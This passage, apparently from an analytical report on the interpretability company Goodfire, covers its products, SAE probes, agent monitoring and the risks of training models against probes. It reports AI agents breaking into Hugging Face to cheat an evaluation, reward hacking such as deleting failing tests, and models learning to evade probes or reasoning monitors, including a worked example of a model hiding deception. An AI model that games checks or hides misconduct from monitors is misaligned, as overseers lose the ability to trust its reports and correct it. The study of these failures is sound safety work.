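Developers could also read features without changing them. In one of Goodfire's examples, Ember added up the activations of several sarcasm features and picked out tweets with a total above 1.0. In another, a chatbot switched to detailed programming instructions whenever a feature for "user is requesting code" passed a threshold. At least four of the seven main uses that Contrary Research describes depend on reading features, so Goodfire was offering detection from the start.

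Ember cost $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens. Goodfire allowed 1,000 label searches a minute but only 30 uses of auto steer, presumably because auto steer needed much more computing power.

Customers were paying mainly for convenience. On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Goodfire released the autoencoders for both Llama models for free. Anyone with enough computing power could then do much of what Ember did. The release helped other researchers and is some evidence against the fear that a venture-funded company will keep its methods secret, but it left Goodfire with little to stop a competitor from offering the same service.

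Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says the company removed features from its public API if they were associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour, though safety researchers could ask for access. It makes sense to remove a feature that makes a model more malicious when strengthened, but the same feature might help a customer detect malicious behaviour, so the restriction also made Ember less useful as a safety monitor.

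Ember's early users were mostly researchers. More than 200 people in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon the month before the launch, and they probably didn't pay. The early partners were Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. In May 2025 Goodfire added Paint with Ember, a striking demonstration that let people make pictures by placing any of 10,240 features on a 16-by-16 grid inside an image model. It isn't obvious who would have bought it.

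Ember seems to be no longer on sale. By September 2026, the product menu on Goodfire's website listed only a newer platform called Silico, though Goodfire may still run Ember for some earlier customers. Low prices were one problem. Another is that an autoencoder works only on the model whose activations it learned from, so each time customers move to a newer model, someone has to train another autoencoder and label its features again. Llama models from 2024 were also far behind the best systems by 2026, and few businesses would choose a worse model just because they could see inside it.

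### Finding personal data for Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in text from its customers. Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire discussed the project on the podcast Latent Space. Goodfire couldn't train the detector on real customer data, and the detector had to work in both English and Japanese.

Goodfire called the method "SAE probes" when it wrote about the project in October 2025. An ordinary probe works directly on a model's activations, whereas an SAE probe first uses a sparse autoencoder to turn them into features. A small classifier then uses those features to detect personal data in the text. It might learn, for example, to flag text when features for street addresses or telephone numbers are active.

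The ban on real data made this test much harder, because a detector that learns from invented messages may pick up their quirks. If all the invented addresses are neatly formatted, it may miss one that a customer types in a hurry. An ordinary probe on the larger Llama model gives a weight to each of 8,192 numbers, and nobody can tell from reading the weights whether some of them respond to neat formatting. An SAE probe gives its weights to labelled features, so an engineer can notice that the probe relies on a feature labelled "business letters" and fix the problem. The features may also help with the second constraint if the address feature responds to both languages.

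Those are good reasons to choose an SAE probe, but they don't guarantee better accuracy. Latent Space also covered the method's limits, including cases where classifiers using SAE features did worse than classifiers using the raw activations. The classifier may need the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Judging whether interpretability helped Rakuten would require comparing the SAE probe with an ordinary probe and with a language model that reads each message and answers whether it contains personal data. If the language model were just as accurate, the probe's advantage would be its lower cost. The autoencoder would have added only the readable labels if an ordinary probe matched the SAE probe's accuracy.

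The project is still one of the better examples of a customer giving researchers a useful problem. Rakuten's rules forced Goodfire to study how well probes trained on invented data work on real data, a question that researchers free to choose any dataset might well have avoided. Safety researchers face a similar difficulty when they train deception probes on artificial examples, but results are easier to check with personal data because a person can look at a real message and see whether the probe was right.

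### From selected partners to a subscription

By its Series B in February 2026, Goodfire was describing its product as a "model design environment". Its researchers used the platform both on their own and with customers to study a model and its data, change the model's behaviour, and monitor it in use. Goodfire said it worked "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, and named Microsoft among its partners.

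Goodfire's own research engineers staff its seven-figure projects, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, so customers were paying largely for their labor. Large businesses also often require a SOC 2 Type II certification, an auditor's report on how a company protects data, before they give a supplier access to their systems. Goodfire announced in May 2026 that it had obtained one.

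The models were also getting much larger. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, more than 14 times as many as Ember's larger Llama. The models that businesses use also reason over many steps and operate other software, which small research models usually don't do. Goodfire needed this infrastructure for its customers, but it is also useful for safety research.

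Silico grew out of Goodfire's internal tools and costs businesses $1,000 a month per user. A user gives it a research goal, such as finding out why a model makes a certain mistake, and an AI agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that a person can inspect. AI Engineer lists probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis (changing something inside a model to see what it affects) and data attribution (tracing behaviour back to training examples) among Silico's tools. The research firm Verdantix reports that individual researchers can download Silico for a Mac, while businesses can install it on their own computers and get some consulting support.

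Goodfire needed a product like Silico to grow without assigning a team to every customer. Five subscriptions cost $60,000 a year, while a staffed project costs $1 million or more. Goodfire would need about 8,300 subscriptions to earn $100 million a year from Silico. That is more than 50 times the number of full-time interpretability researchers Ho thought existed in 2025, so most buyers would have to be ordinary machine-learning engineers.

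SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which gives the correct figure of $150 million in its text, quotes Yanda Erlich, an investor at B Capital. He said that when he was an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking the training of models, thousands of teams there could monitor their models but couldn't understand why the models behaved as they did. Those teams may well buy Silico if it saves them time. They may also use it mostly for routine engineering, since an agent that can plan and run experiments is useful even for work that has little to do with interpretability.

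Goodfire plans special prices and grants for people working on safety. This fits its status as a public benefit corporation and would help researchers who can't afford $12,000 a year. Silico makes such help easier to offer, because discounting software costs Goodfire much less than consulting for free would.

### Checking data before training

In June 2026, Goodfire published *Predictive Data Debugging*, a paper about predicting, before training, what a model will learn from a dataset. Developers normally discover problems in their data after they have paid for training and the model has learned an unwanted behavior.

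A simple version of the idea could work much like Ember's contrastive search. Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and people have marked the better answer in each pair. It plans to train its chatbot to prefer those answers. Before training, it runs all 20,000 answers through the existing model and finds that a feature for flattery is active in 30% of the preferred answers but only 10% of the rejected ones. Training on the pairs will probably teach the chatbot to flatter people. The company can then remove or rewrite some of the pairs.

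Customers can easily see the value of this check, because one failed training run may cost more than it does. Researchers also have to make predictions that can turn out wrong. If they train one copy of the chatbot on the original data and it doesn't become more flattering, either the feature's label is bad or they have misunderstood how the data affects the model. Sharkey and colleagues proposed using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour as a test, and this check is much closer to that than a customer's report that a repaired model seems better.

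### Scientific partners

It isn't known whether Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic or Prima Mente pays Goodfire. Each could have gained from working with Goodfire without any payment.

Arc, a nonprofit, was one of Goodfire's first collaborators. Goodfire helped Arc understand Evo 2, a leading DNA model, and got access to the people behind it. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said Goodfire's tools had let his institute extract new biological concepts from the model. His statement appears alongside praise from investors in the Series A announcement, reproduced by SVDaily. Such an endorsement can make a respected scientific partner valuable to a startup even if the partner never pays anything.

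Mayo Clinic could more easily afford Goodfire's usual prices. The two organisations announced a collaboration on genomic medicine in September 2025 to find out what AI models have learned about genes and disease. Goodfire says such work also helps to reduce confounders, which are misleading patterns such as a difference between two hospitals' equipment that a model wrongly treats as a sign of illness.

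Prima Mente, which built the Alzheimer's model, got a possible set of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) and a simpler way to test for them. It might have paid a fee or promised Goodfire a share of future income, or the companies might have split the work. In July 2025, Goodfire announced another partnership, with Radical AI, which researches new materials.

These partners want something different from what Rakuten wanted. A business that needs to find addresses is satisfied with a detector that works. Prima Mente already had a model that could detect Alzheimer's, so it had little use for another detector and wanted to know how its model detected the disease. Scientific organisations are therefore the most natural customers for deeper explanations, so it matters a great deal whether they pay.

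Goodfire now has a version of Silico for the life sciences. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company promises to show customers when a model's predictions come from real understanding of biology. If research groups keep renewing their subscriptions, that will be better evidence of demand than a list of partners.

### Monitoring agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave companies a new reason to worry about what their own agents were doing. *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Ho responded by stepping up Goodfire's work on interpreting agents.

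In September, Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Goodfire's researchers found a clear signal in models' activations when this happened and built probes to detect it. The paper has 18 authors, so it was a substantial project for a company that had about 40 employees in March.

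In October, Goodfire began offering monitoring to users of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. A business that rents a closed model from a frontier lab can't use a probe because it never sees the model's activations. A host like Baseten runs models on its own computers, so it can read their activations as they appear.

According to one secondary report, the monitor caught 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Monitoring 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for the alternative, presumably a language model that reads the transcripts. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often agents misbehave.

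If 1% of 1,500 sessions are bad, 15 are bad and 1,485 are safe. The monitor catches about 14 of the bad ones (0.94 × 15) and also flags about 129 of the safe ones (0.087 × 1,485). Only about one in ten of those 143 alarms is real.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 282 of 300 | 104 | 73% |
| 1% | 14 of 15 | 129 | 10% |
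| 0.1% | 1.4 of 1.5 | 130 | 1% |

The false alarms could easily cost more than the monitor. At five minutes each, a person would need about 12 hours to review the 143 alarms. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $600, so the $182 saved with the cheaper monitor hardly matters.

A better system would use the probe as a first filter and run the more expensive method only on the sessions it flagged. At $233 for 1,500 sessions, checking the 143 flagged ones would cost about $22, bringing the total to $73. People would then review only the remaining alarms. Apollo Research, one of Ember's early partners, has a competing product called Watcher that also works in stages. A fast filter passes suspicious actions to a more capable checker, which can block them or ask a person to decide. However, the second stage can't recover a bad session that the first one missed.

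Goodfire could also set a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more bad sessions. The right setting depends on the customer. For Rakuten, a false alarm might only mean hiding a harmless number in a message, while a missed address could breach someone's privacy. For a company whose agents do long and expensive tasks, stopping one safe session in 12 would be a serious nuisance.

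Despite its 94% detection rate, the monitor may miss the same agent repeatedly, because if it doesn't recognise some form of cheating, it may miss it every time. It would almost certainly catch an agent that misbehaved in three sessions if it had an independent 6% chance of missing each one, but its mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

### Competition from simpler monitoring

Other companies also sell tools for monitoring agents. Inc. Russia reports that the startup investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with this monitoring, and that three startups in the area, Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Goodfire has to persuade customers that activations reveal something that cheaper or simpler products miss.

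The best argument for monitoring activations is that they may be harder for a model to fake than its visible behaviour. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers a model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, and some agents in the July attack did write down plans to deceive. But Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, warns that models can write selectively when they detect possible monitoring, and increasingly work without writing down their reasoning. Some developers also make the summaries of their models' reasoning less clear, to stop competitors from training on them.

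The programmer and blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed records of network activity, analysed with ordinary security tools. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic didn't monitor their networks carefully enough, and he worries that one model can trick another model that is checking it. A probe avoids some of this danger because it doesn't read what the agent says. But Willison's approach would catch an agent connecting to a forbidden server even if nobody had thought to build a probe for that. Most customers would probably do well to start with good records and add probes later.

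### Probes and sparse autoencoders as products

Both methods take little computation to run once someone has built them. For each token, the larger Llama does very roughly 70 billion multiplications. An ordinary probe that reads one layer adds 8,192, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features adds about 540 million, less than 1% of the Llama's own. A second model with 8 billion parameters reading the same text would do about a million times as many multiplications as the probe. A probe's arithmetic therefore can't explain the reported $51 for 1,500 sessions, which must mostly cover other computing or Goodfire's charge for the service.

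Probes and autoencoders differ mainly in what it takes to build them. A probe needs examples of one behaviour, while an autoencoder needs activations from an enormous amount of text, and then thousands of features have to be labelled. An autoencoder should be better value for a customer who wants to investigate hundreds of concepts or doesn't yet know what to look for, but a customer with three known problems can just buy three probes.

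Research from 2025 also favoured ordinary probes for detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes with autoencoders on 113 datasets, including in situations where autoencoders ought to help, such as when labels are scarce or unreliable. Autoencoders won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better at detecting kinds of harmful request that were missing from their training data, and the team decided to make autoencoders a lower priority.

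These results support Goodfire's move towards probes, but they make it harder to tell whether customers caused it. Many researchers elsewhere had lost enthusiasm for autoencoders. Goodfire's founders told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that they had moved from autoencoders towards studying the geometry of activations, the shapes that related concepts form together. A donor-funded lab reading the same papers might have dropped autoencoders too.

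Anthropic has done some of the best-known work on sparse autoencoders, but according to Booth it uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. It doesn't need to sell interpretability to anyone, so its choice suggests that probes are popular for monitoring because they suit the job.

Customers also still want deeper explanations. Silico includes autoencoders and causal analysis as well as probes, and scientific partners have little use for a simple detector. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which IT之家 calls model forensics, is meant to find problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. A probe can flag a problem, but OpenAI's researchers will still need to know what caused it.

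### Whether a cheap monitor is enough

Probes that detect harmful behaviour make people safer, though a sceptic could say that Goodfire raised money to understand AI and is now selling monitoring tools. If a probe stops an agent from stealing data, it doesn't matter much to the data's owner that nobody fully understands the agent. Low cost matters too, because a company that can afford to monitor every session will catch things it would miss by checking one in a hundred.

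Reward hacking makes this reply stronger than it would have been in 2024. Customers have a strong commercial reason to catch it, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the work they paid for. Reward hacking is also a safety problem, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Ho's assumption that short-term and long-term problems overlap looks much more plausible here than for chatbots that give medical advice.

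But a probe for reward hacking may miss an agent with a hidden aim that never leads it to cheat on a task. A customer whose monitor catches 94% of known problems may see no reason to pay for the slower work of finding such aims.

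## Selling interpretability for use in training

A monitor can detect when a company's agent is cheating, but the company would presumably prefer an agent that doesn't cheat. Goodfire hopes to provide that too, by using what it can read inside a model to control what the model learns. It calls this "intentional design" and advertises Silico as a platform for it. Commercial and safety aims may conflict more over this product than over anything else Goodfire sells, because a training method could make a model look better to the buyer while making its remaining faults harder to find.

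### Choosing what each example teaches

In the February 2026 Goodfire essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath described current training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, without seeing what the model learned from any particular example. McGrath wants to look inside the model during training and change what it is learning.

One of his examples is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. For each text, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's connections so that the model becomes slightly more likely to produce that text. Repeating these adjustments is called gradient descent. After training on many such texts, the model is better at maths, but it also talks like a pirate all the time.

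Goodfire uses features to separate the two lessons. Suppose a toy model with three neurons has a feature for maths, (1, 0, 0), and one for pirate talk, (0, 0.8, 0.6). A training example pushes the activations by (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Multiplying these numbers by the matching ones in each feature and adding the results, as a probe does, gives 0.3 for maths and 0.5 for pirate talk, so this example mostly teaches the model to talk like a pirate. McGrath's calculation also accounts for how active each feature is, and averages over the whole text. In his real example, training also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had asked for.

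McGrath says the obvious solution, deleting the pirate part of the push to leave (0.3, 0, 0), eventually fails. The training texts are still full of pirate talk, so training keeps pushing the model towards it, and the model learns some other pattern that produces it. He calls this fighting gradient descent.

The alternative is to change the training so that learning the unwanted trait does little to reduce the model's error. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam gave the example of preventative steering, in which researchers artificially strengthen the unwanted trait while the model trains. If the training texts contain pirate talk, a model already steered to talk like a pirate can match them without changing its connections, so most of the pirate talk should disappear when the steering stops.

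McGrath admitted that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as training on pairs of answers with and without pirate talk. But Goodfire's approach would need no extra data and could work on each example separately. He imagines using a language model with written principles to review each update and select what the model being trained should learn from it. This could help with safety, because researchers have found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general.

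Intentional design could also save customers money. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that if a model could learn from one example what would otherwise take a hundred, developers could do much more with the same computing power. He hasn't shown that intentional design can make models learn this efficiently, and he said that for now some versions need substantially more computing power.

### The hallucination experiment

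Goodfire's first published demonstration was about hallucinations, the made-up facts that language models present as true. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) put roughly 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They requested long answers full of specific facts. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then picked out nearly five million claims from the answers and checked them with web searches. About 23% of the claims were unsupported.

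The researchers used these results to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts Gemma to keep the claim, correct it or withdraw it. The other two probes estimate whether a correction or a withdrawal has dealt with the error.

The scores from these last two probes became the reward. Gemma wrote 32 responses to each suspect claim. If the responses scored 0.3 on average, training made one that scored 0.7 more likely and one that scored 0.2 less likely. Gemma also had to write clearly and be specific about what was wrong. Withdrawals received a lower reward than good corrections, since otherwise the model could have collected easy rewards by withdrawing every claim.

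The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the text that the trained model had written. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations.

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, show where it came from.

| Version | Made-up claims per answer |
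|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after allowing for errors it fixed or withdrew and true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 |

The trained model hallucinated only 10% less on its own. Most of the improvement came from inserting corrections into its answers, which stopped early mistakes from leading to later ones and seemed to make the model more careful. A customer who wants the full 58% reduction therefore has to keep running the probes after training.

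The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no extra training, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Ordinary training on examples of corrections and withdrawals raised this to 39%, though the researchers tested that version only once. Using the probes as rewards clearly did better. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers also tried rewarding Gemma according to its own written judgements, but this made it hallucinate more.

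The probes' main advantage over a proper fact-checker was their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimated that calculating the rewards with Gemini and web searches would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. The probes cost about $3,800, not counting the initial data labelling.

The training did little damage to the model's general abilities, and it made about as many claims per answer as before. But it became too willing to withdraw claims. The detector wrongly flagged a true claim about once per answer. The original model kept such claims 37% of the time, while the trained one almost never did. The inserted corrections also badly disrupted about 3% of answers. In one, the model discussed a real Supreme Court case, then said it had never heard of it, and kept alternating between the two.

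### Whether the probes still worked

The probe that detects hallucinations caught about 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards. This offers limited reassurance, because Gemma got no reward for lowering that probe's readings. Its rewards came from the probes that graded its corrections and withdrawals, so training was more likely to make those probes unreliable.

Prasad and colleagues also used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, reading activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. About 55% of the chosen attempts dealt with the error whichever model the activations came from, so the probes still worked on the trained model.

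Gemma almost certainly learned to correct itself, rather than to write convincing nonsense that fooled the probes on both models. The best evidence comes from Gemini, which graded the attempts with the help of web searches. By its grading, the share of single attempts that properly dealt with the error rose from 17% to 52% during training. Gemini's grades aren't completely independent evidence, because the probes had learned to imitate its judgements, but the researchers also checked many results by hand.

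McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that if the researchers trained the model too hard, it became incoherent before it learned to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result. Goodfire called it "only a first data point" in a blog post that shares the title of its paper, *Features as Rewards*.

### How a detector stops being a check

A detector that played no part in training can serve as a held-out check on a model, because training didn't specifically select for passing it. If a good deception probe that wasn't used in training finds nothing, the model is less likely to be deceptive.

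Suppose the developer now rewards the model whenever the probe finds no deception. The model can earn this reward by becoming honest, or by remaining deceptive and changing its wording or activations so that the probe no longer responds. The reward is the same either way, so training will favour whichever change is easier to learn. After training, the developer can no longer tell from a clean reading which change took place.

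In this invented example, a developer trains two copies of a model that deceives users in 20% of its answers.

| Model | Answers that deceive | Answers the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 18% |
| Copy that became honest | 2% | 2% |
| Copy that learned to hide | 19% | 2% |

The developer sees only the last column, so would conclude that training worked equally well on both copies. The copy that learned to hide is more dangerous than the original model, because it deceives people almost as often and the developer has stopped worrying about it.

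Researchers can check whether a model has made up a fact but not whether it has hidden aims, so Goodfire's success with hallucinations doesn't show that the method is safe to use against deception.

OpenAI has found this kind of hiding in the reasoning that models write down before they act. As Labenz explained on The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it cheated again without writing down its plans. AI safety researchers often call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Critics of Goodfire fear that training on activations will have the same result. Researchers can check a model's reasoning if its answers are misleading, and its activations if its reasoning is misleading, but they would have nothing deeper to check if the activations became misleading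 too.

One critic disliked McGrath's complaint about guess-and-check because they thought the separation between training and testing was among the best assurances that nobody had optimised a model's internals to look good. Amodei has proposed keeping interpretability as a final test for this purpose.

### The conditions McGrath set

McGrath's essay for Goodfire called this "a real tension". He suggested that developers could use one set of interpretability tools in training and another in testing. Tools for training run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would be suitable. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so it could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate for a long time or models that answer questions about another model's activations. Transluce's decoder is a model of the latter kind, so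 a donor-funded lab might supply the test for a method that a startup sells.

McGrath recognised that this separation might not be complete. The most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so training that defeats one of them might also defeat another. He described all the possible solutions as hypothetical and said they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

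On the podcast, McGrath suggested that this testing might involve an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. He would want the second team to do at least as well on models trained with Goodfire's methods as on other models, unless the methods had really removed the fault. These are good conditions, but Goodfire would decide whether its own product had met them.

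### Nanda's defence of the research

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had commented on McGrath's essay before publication, thought many of the critics were too quick to condemn the whole area, in which he had worked himself. He pointed out that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and saw no fundamental reason to allow rewarding good behaviour but forbid using a model's internals. Internals might also let developers reward things they can't see in behaviour, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason.

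Nanda argued that the danger depends on the details, and he worried more about developers who keep retraining their probe, for example every 100 steps, than about those who keep it frozen. If a model learns to avoid a frozen probe, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards that finds the fault. But if the developer replaces the probe each time the model learns to avoid it, training may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda also thought retraining would probably make the method more effective, which would tempt companies to use the more dangerous version.

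How the probe's reading is used to train the model also matters. A developer can calculate exactly how each activation should change to lower the reading, and adjust the model to match. McGrath called this an extremely bad idea, because the model can easily shift its activations to evade the detector. Prasad and colleagues gave their model only a score for what it had written, which provided much less information about how to fool the probe. Nanda found this method less worrying, though he thought it could still break the probe.

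One participant in the discussion suspected that a score might be worse, because exact adjustments would probably teach the model to avoid only one probe, while a score might teach it to think in ways that avoided many. But labs had already trained models using scores from something very like a probe on the model's last layer, and nothing terrible had happened to interpretability as a result. Nanda thought researchers should settle the question with experiments.

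He also thought the risk depended on which behaviour developers wanted to change. Training a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture seemed harmless to him, because a model that learned to evade a probe for untidy code would probably not get better at hiding deception. He considered training against reward hacking riskier, because it might damage researchers' ability to detect deception in general. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are useful as monitors, but by this reasoning they would be among the worst to use as rewards.

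Finally, Nanda doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a final test. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. If he is right, training on internals today would sacrifice less than the critics fear. But it could still keep interpretability from becoming the reliable test that Amodei's plan requires.

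### Who has to prove what

A critic replied that Nanda had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The critic expected AI companies to use any profitable training method unless someone had already shown that it hid faults, and thought companies had trained on written reasoning without first showing that doing so was safe.

Suppose a company sells a method that seems to stop reward hacking. The probe detects cheating by the customer's agents less often, but nobody has an independent detector good enough to confirm that they cheat less. The critic thought a lab would use the method anyway, and that it would be absurd for the seller to act surprised later.

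Nanda answered that "held-out detector" could mean many things. Even if simple probes stopped working, more complex ones might keep working, and a probe for one concept might break while probes for other concepts still worked. He also thought outsiders could easily do the necessary research. Even if Goodfire never checked its methods, he would probably get a junior researcher to check them.

He added that showing a model had hidden something from a probe wouldn't be enough. Researchers would also have to show that the training had failed to fix the behaviour or had broken a tool that people really needed. That standard is reasonable for a research project. The critic's standard seems better for a company about to train a frontier model, because the company can delay using the method until someone has tested it, but may be unable to tell afterwards that something has gone wrong.

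### What other experiments have found

The nonprofit FAR.AI published *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) within days of Goodfire's paper. The study describes models that learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into their code instead of solving the problems. The researchers rewarded the models for passing and penalised them when a deception probe flagged them. Some models became honest, and others learned to hide what they were doing.

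The models hid deception from the probe in two ways. In some, the activations changed so that the probe no longer detected it. This happened even without a penalty for triggering the probe, because activations shifted during training. Other models learned to write text that didn't trigger the probe, usually by including an excuse for the cheating. The penalty encouraged only the second method.

Both results matter for Goodfire. Probes can stop working after ordinary training, so a rule against training on them wouldn't be enough to protect them. Developers would need to recheck their monitors after any serious training. A frozen copy stops a model from earning rewards by changing its own activations, but the model can still learn to write excuses that get past the frozen copy.

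The FAR.AI researchers got honest models when they heavily penalised detected deception and strongly limited how far the model could move from its original behaviour. *The Deception Problem*, FAR.AI's summary for general readers, presents this as evidence that lie detectors can prevent dishonest behaviour. Prasad and colleagues also limited how far Gemma could move, but mainly to keep its writing natural.

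An earlier FAR.AI study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, also found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion. Limiting how much training could change the model helped keep it honest, and the detector's accuracy and the training method also mattered. A model that tries many answers and gets a score for each can discover that undetected lies score highest, which is harder for a model that learns from a single pair of answers to each question.

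These experiments contradict the simplest version of the objection, that training against a detector always teaches a model to hide, but they don't show developers how to do this safely. The researchers could tell honesty from hiding because they had chosen a kind of cheating they could recognise by other means. A developer worried about an unknown hidden aim wouldn't know whether its detector was accurate enough or its penalty high enough.

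### Whether a seller would run the test

Goodfire has tested and disclosed more than a cynic might expect. Prasad and colleagues tested whether their probes still worked after training and published the model's failures. They also tried ordinary training as a comparison, at other researchers' request. Goodfire posted examples of the model's answers online, some with comments, and McGrath said the team had searched for the worst ones to include.

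But these tests probably couldn't have ended the product, because if the probes had failed on made-up facts, Goodfire could have adjusted the method and tried again. A much more threatening result would be that its training taught models to conceal deception from every available tool. Balsam and McGrath already advise against using the methods to train against deception. For now, that gives them a good reason not to sell the dangerous version, but it also makes them less likely to need to find out how dangerous it is.

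Balsam points out that Goodfire would ruin its own monitoring products if it trained models to evade probes. That risk gives the company a reason to run some of the necessary tests, but it has far less reason to look for damage to tools it doesn't sell, such as a lie detector a customer built for itself.

Suppose a company expects to earn $20 million from a training method. An independent auditing game would cost $200,000, and the company thinks there is a 25% chance that the result would show the method hides faults, which would end all sales. Committing to publish the result would therefore cost the company $5 million in expected sales, plus the price of the test. A pass would have to bring in about $7 million of extra sales to make this worthwhile, and customers who can't see the hidden faults may not pay that much more for a method that has passed. But if customers refused to buy without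 the test, the company would have to run it.

Sellers also have an incentive to publish selectively. Goodfire benefits when researchers show that crude methods fail, because its own more careful methods then look valuable. Publishing a serious failure of its best method would help the field just as much but could cost the company a lot of money.

Outsiders can correct for this if they know how the method works. Anyone can download Gemma, so another group could repeat the hallucination experiment and train for longer, but they can't do the same with the unpublished methods for choosing what each example teaches. If a frontier lab bought exclusive rights to one of these methods, neither company would have much reason to reveal a problem. The critic who questioned McGrath about customers thought research on the dangers was valuable, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do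 it, partly because of its commercial focus and its agreements with staff.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire could raise a milder version of the problem, because OpenAI's researchers may change a training run when they dislike what Goodfire finds in it. If they keep making changes until the readings look good, the readings will become weaker evidence that the model is safe. People choosing between a few versions put far less pressure on a detector than an automatic reward does. Gemma's training involved nearly 12 million scored attempts to get good readings from the probes. Even so, OpenAI would be wise to have Transluce or another outside group examine the finished models with tools that weren't used in those decisions.

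## Basic research at a venture-funded company, and how its claims have held up

Critics of venture funding expect investors to crowd out research that no customer is asking for and to encourage companies to overstate their findings. Goodfire has published enough to test both predictions.

### Research without an obvious buyer

Much of Goodfire's research would be hard to sell. Lee Sharkey's team works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters instead of its activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. For example, a connection of strength 5 might be the sum of 3 from a mechanism that handles dates and 2 from one that handles names. If the researchers have split the whole network correctly, the pieces add up to the original, and deleting the names piece leaves the model's handling of dates unchanged.

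The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains why a list of features may not be enough. Some networks represent the days of the week around a circle, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. An autoencoder that finds seven separate features misses the circle, which explains how the network gets from Monday to Tuesday. Sharkey's team hopes to find the mechanism that performs the rotation.

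In a 2025 paper on memorisation, other Goodfire researchers separated the parts of a model's parameters that store particular passages from the parts it uses for many kinds of text. Without the first kind, the model lost most of its ability to recite passages from its training data but could still do most logical reasoning. It also got worse at arithmetic, which suggests it had partly memorised its sums. Companies might eventually pay for this work, since they worry about models that reproduce copyrighted text or personal data.

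In May 2026, Goodfire began a series of posts on the geometry of activations. One image model represents a rabbit across several dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't expect any single tool to be enough. He thought researchers would need one method for the activations that pass between layers and another, parameter decomposition, for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. He said the neurons were already fairly easy to study.

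Goodfire's researchers have worked on several rival ideas about what the basic units of a network are. If investors had tied the company to its first product, the researchers would have had a strong reason to keep defending sparse autoencoders instead. Their work on rival ideas is therefore good evidence that basic research has survived at Goodfire so far, though it doesn't show how much staff time or computing power goes to that research. The model by Aghion and colleagues also predicts that researchers will have more freedom now than shortly before a sale.

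Goodfire has also been fairly open. It has released the code for parameter decomposition and its autoencoders for Llama, although it retired its public autoencoder demonstration and API in February 2026. It has withheld some of its methods for controlling what a model learns in training, which is consistent with both the commercial and the safety reasons that McGrath gave. Its full account of the hallucination experiment is somewhat at odds with a purely commercial explanation.

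### Cammarata's claim about neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argued that most neurons in modern networks have one main job, so researchers can study them without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

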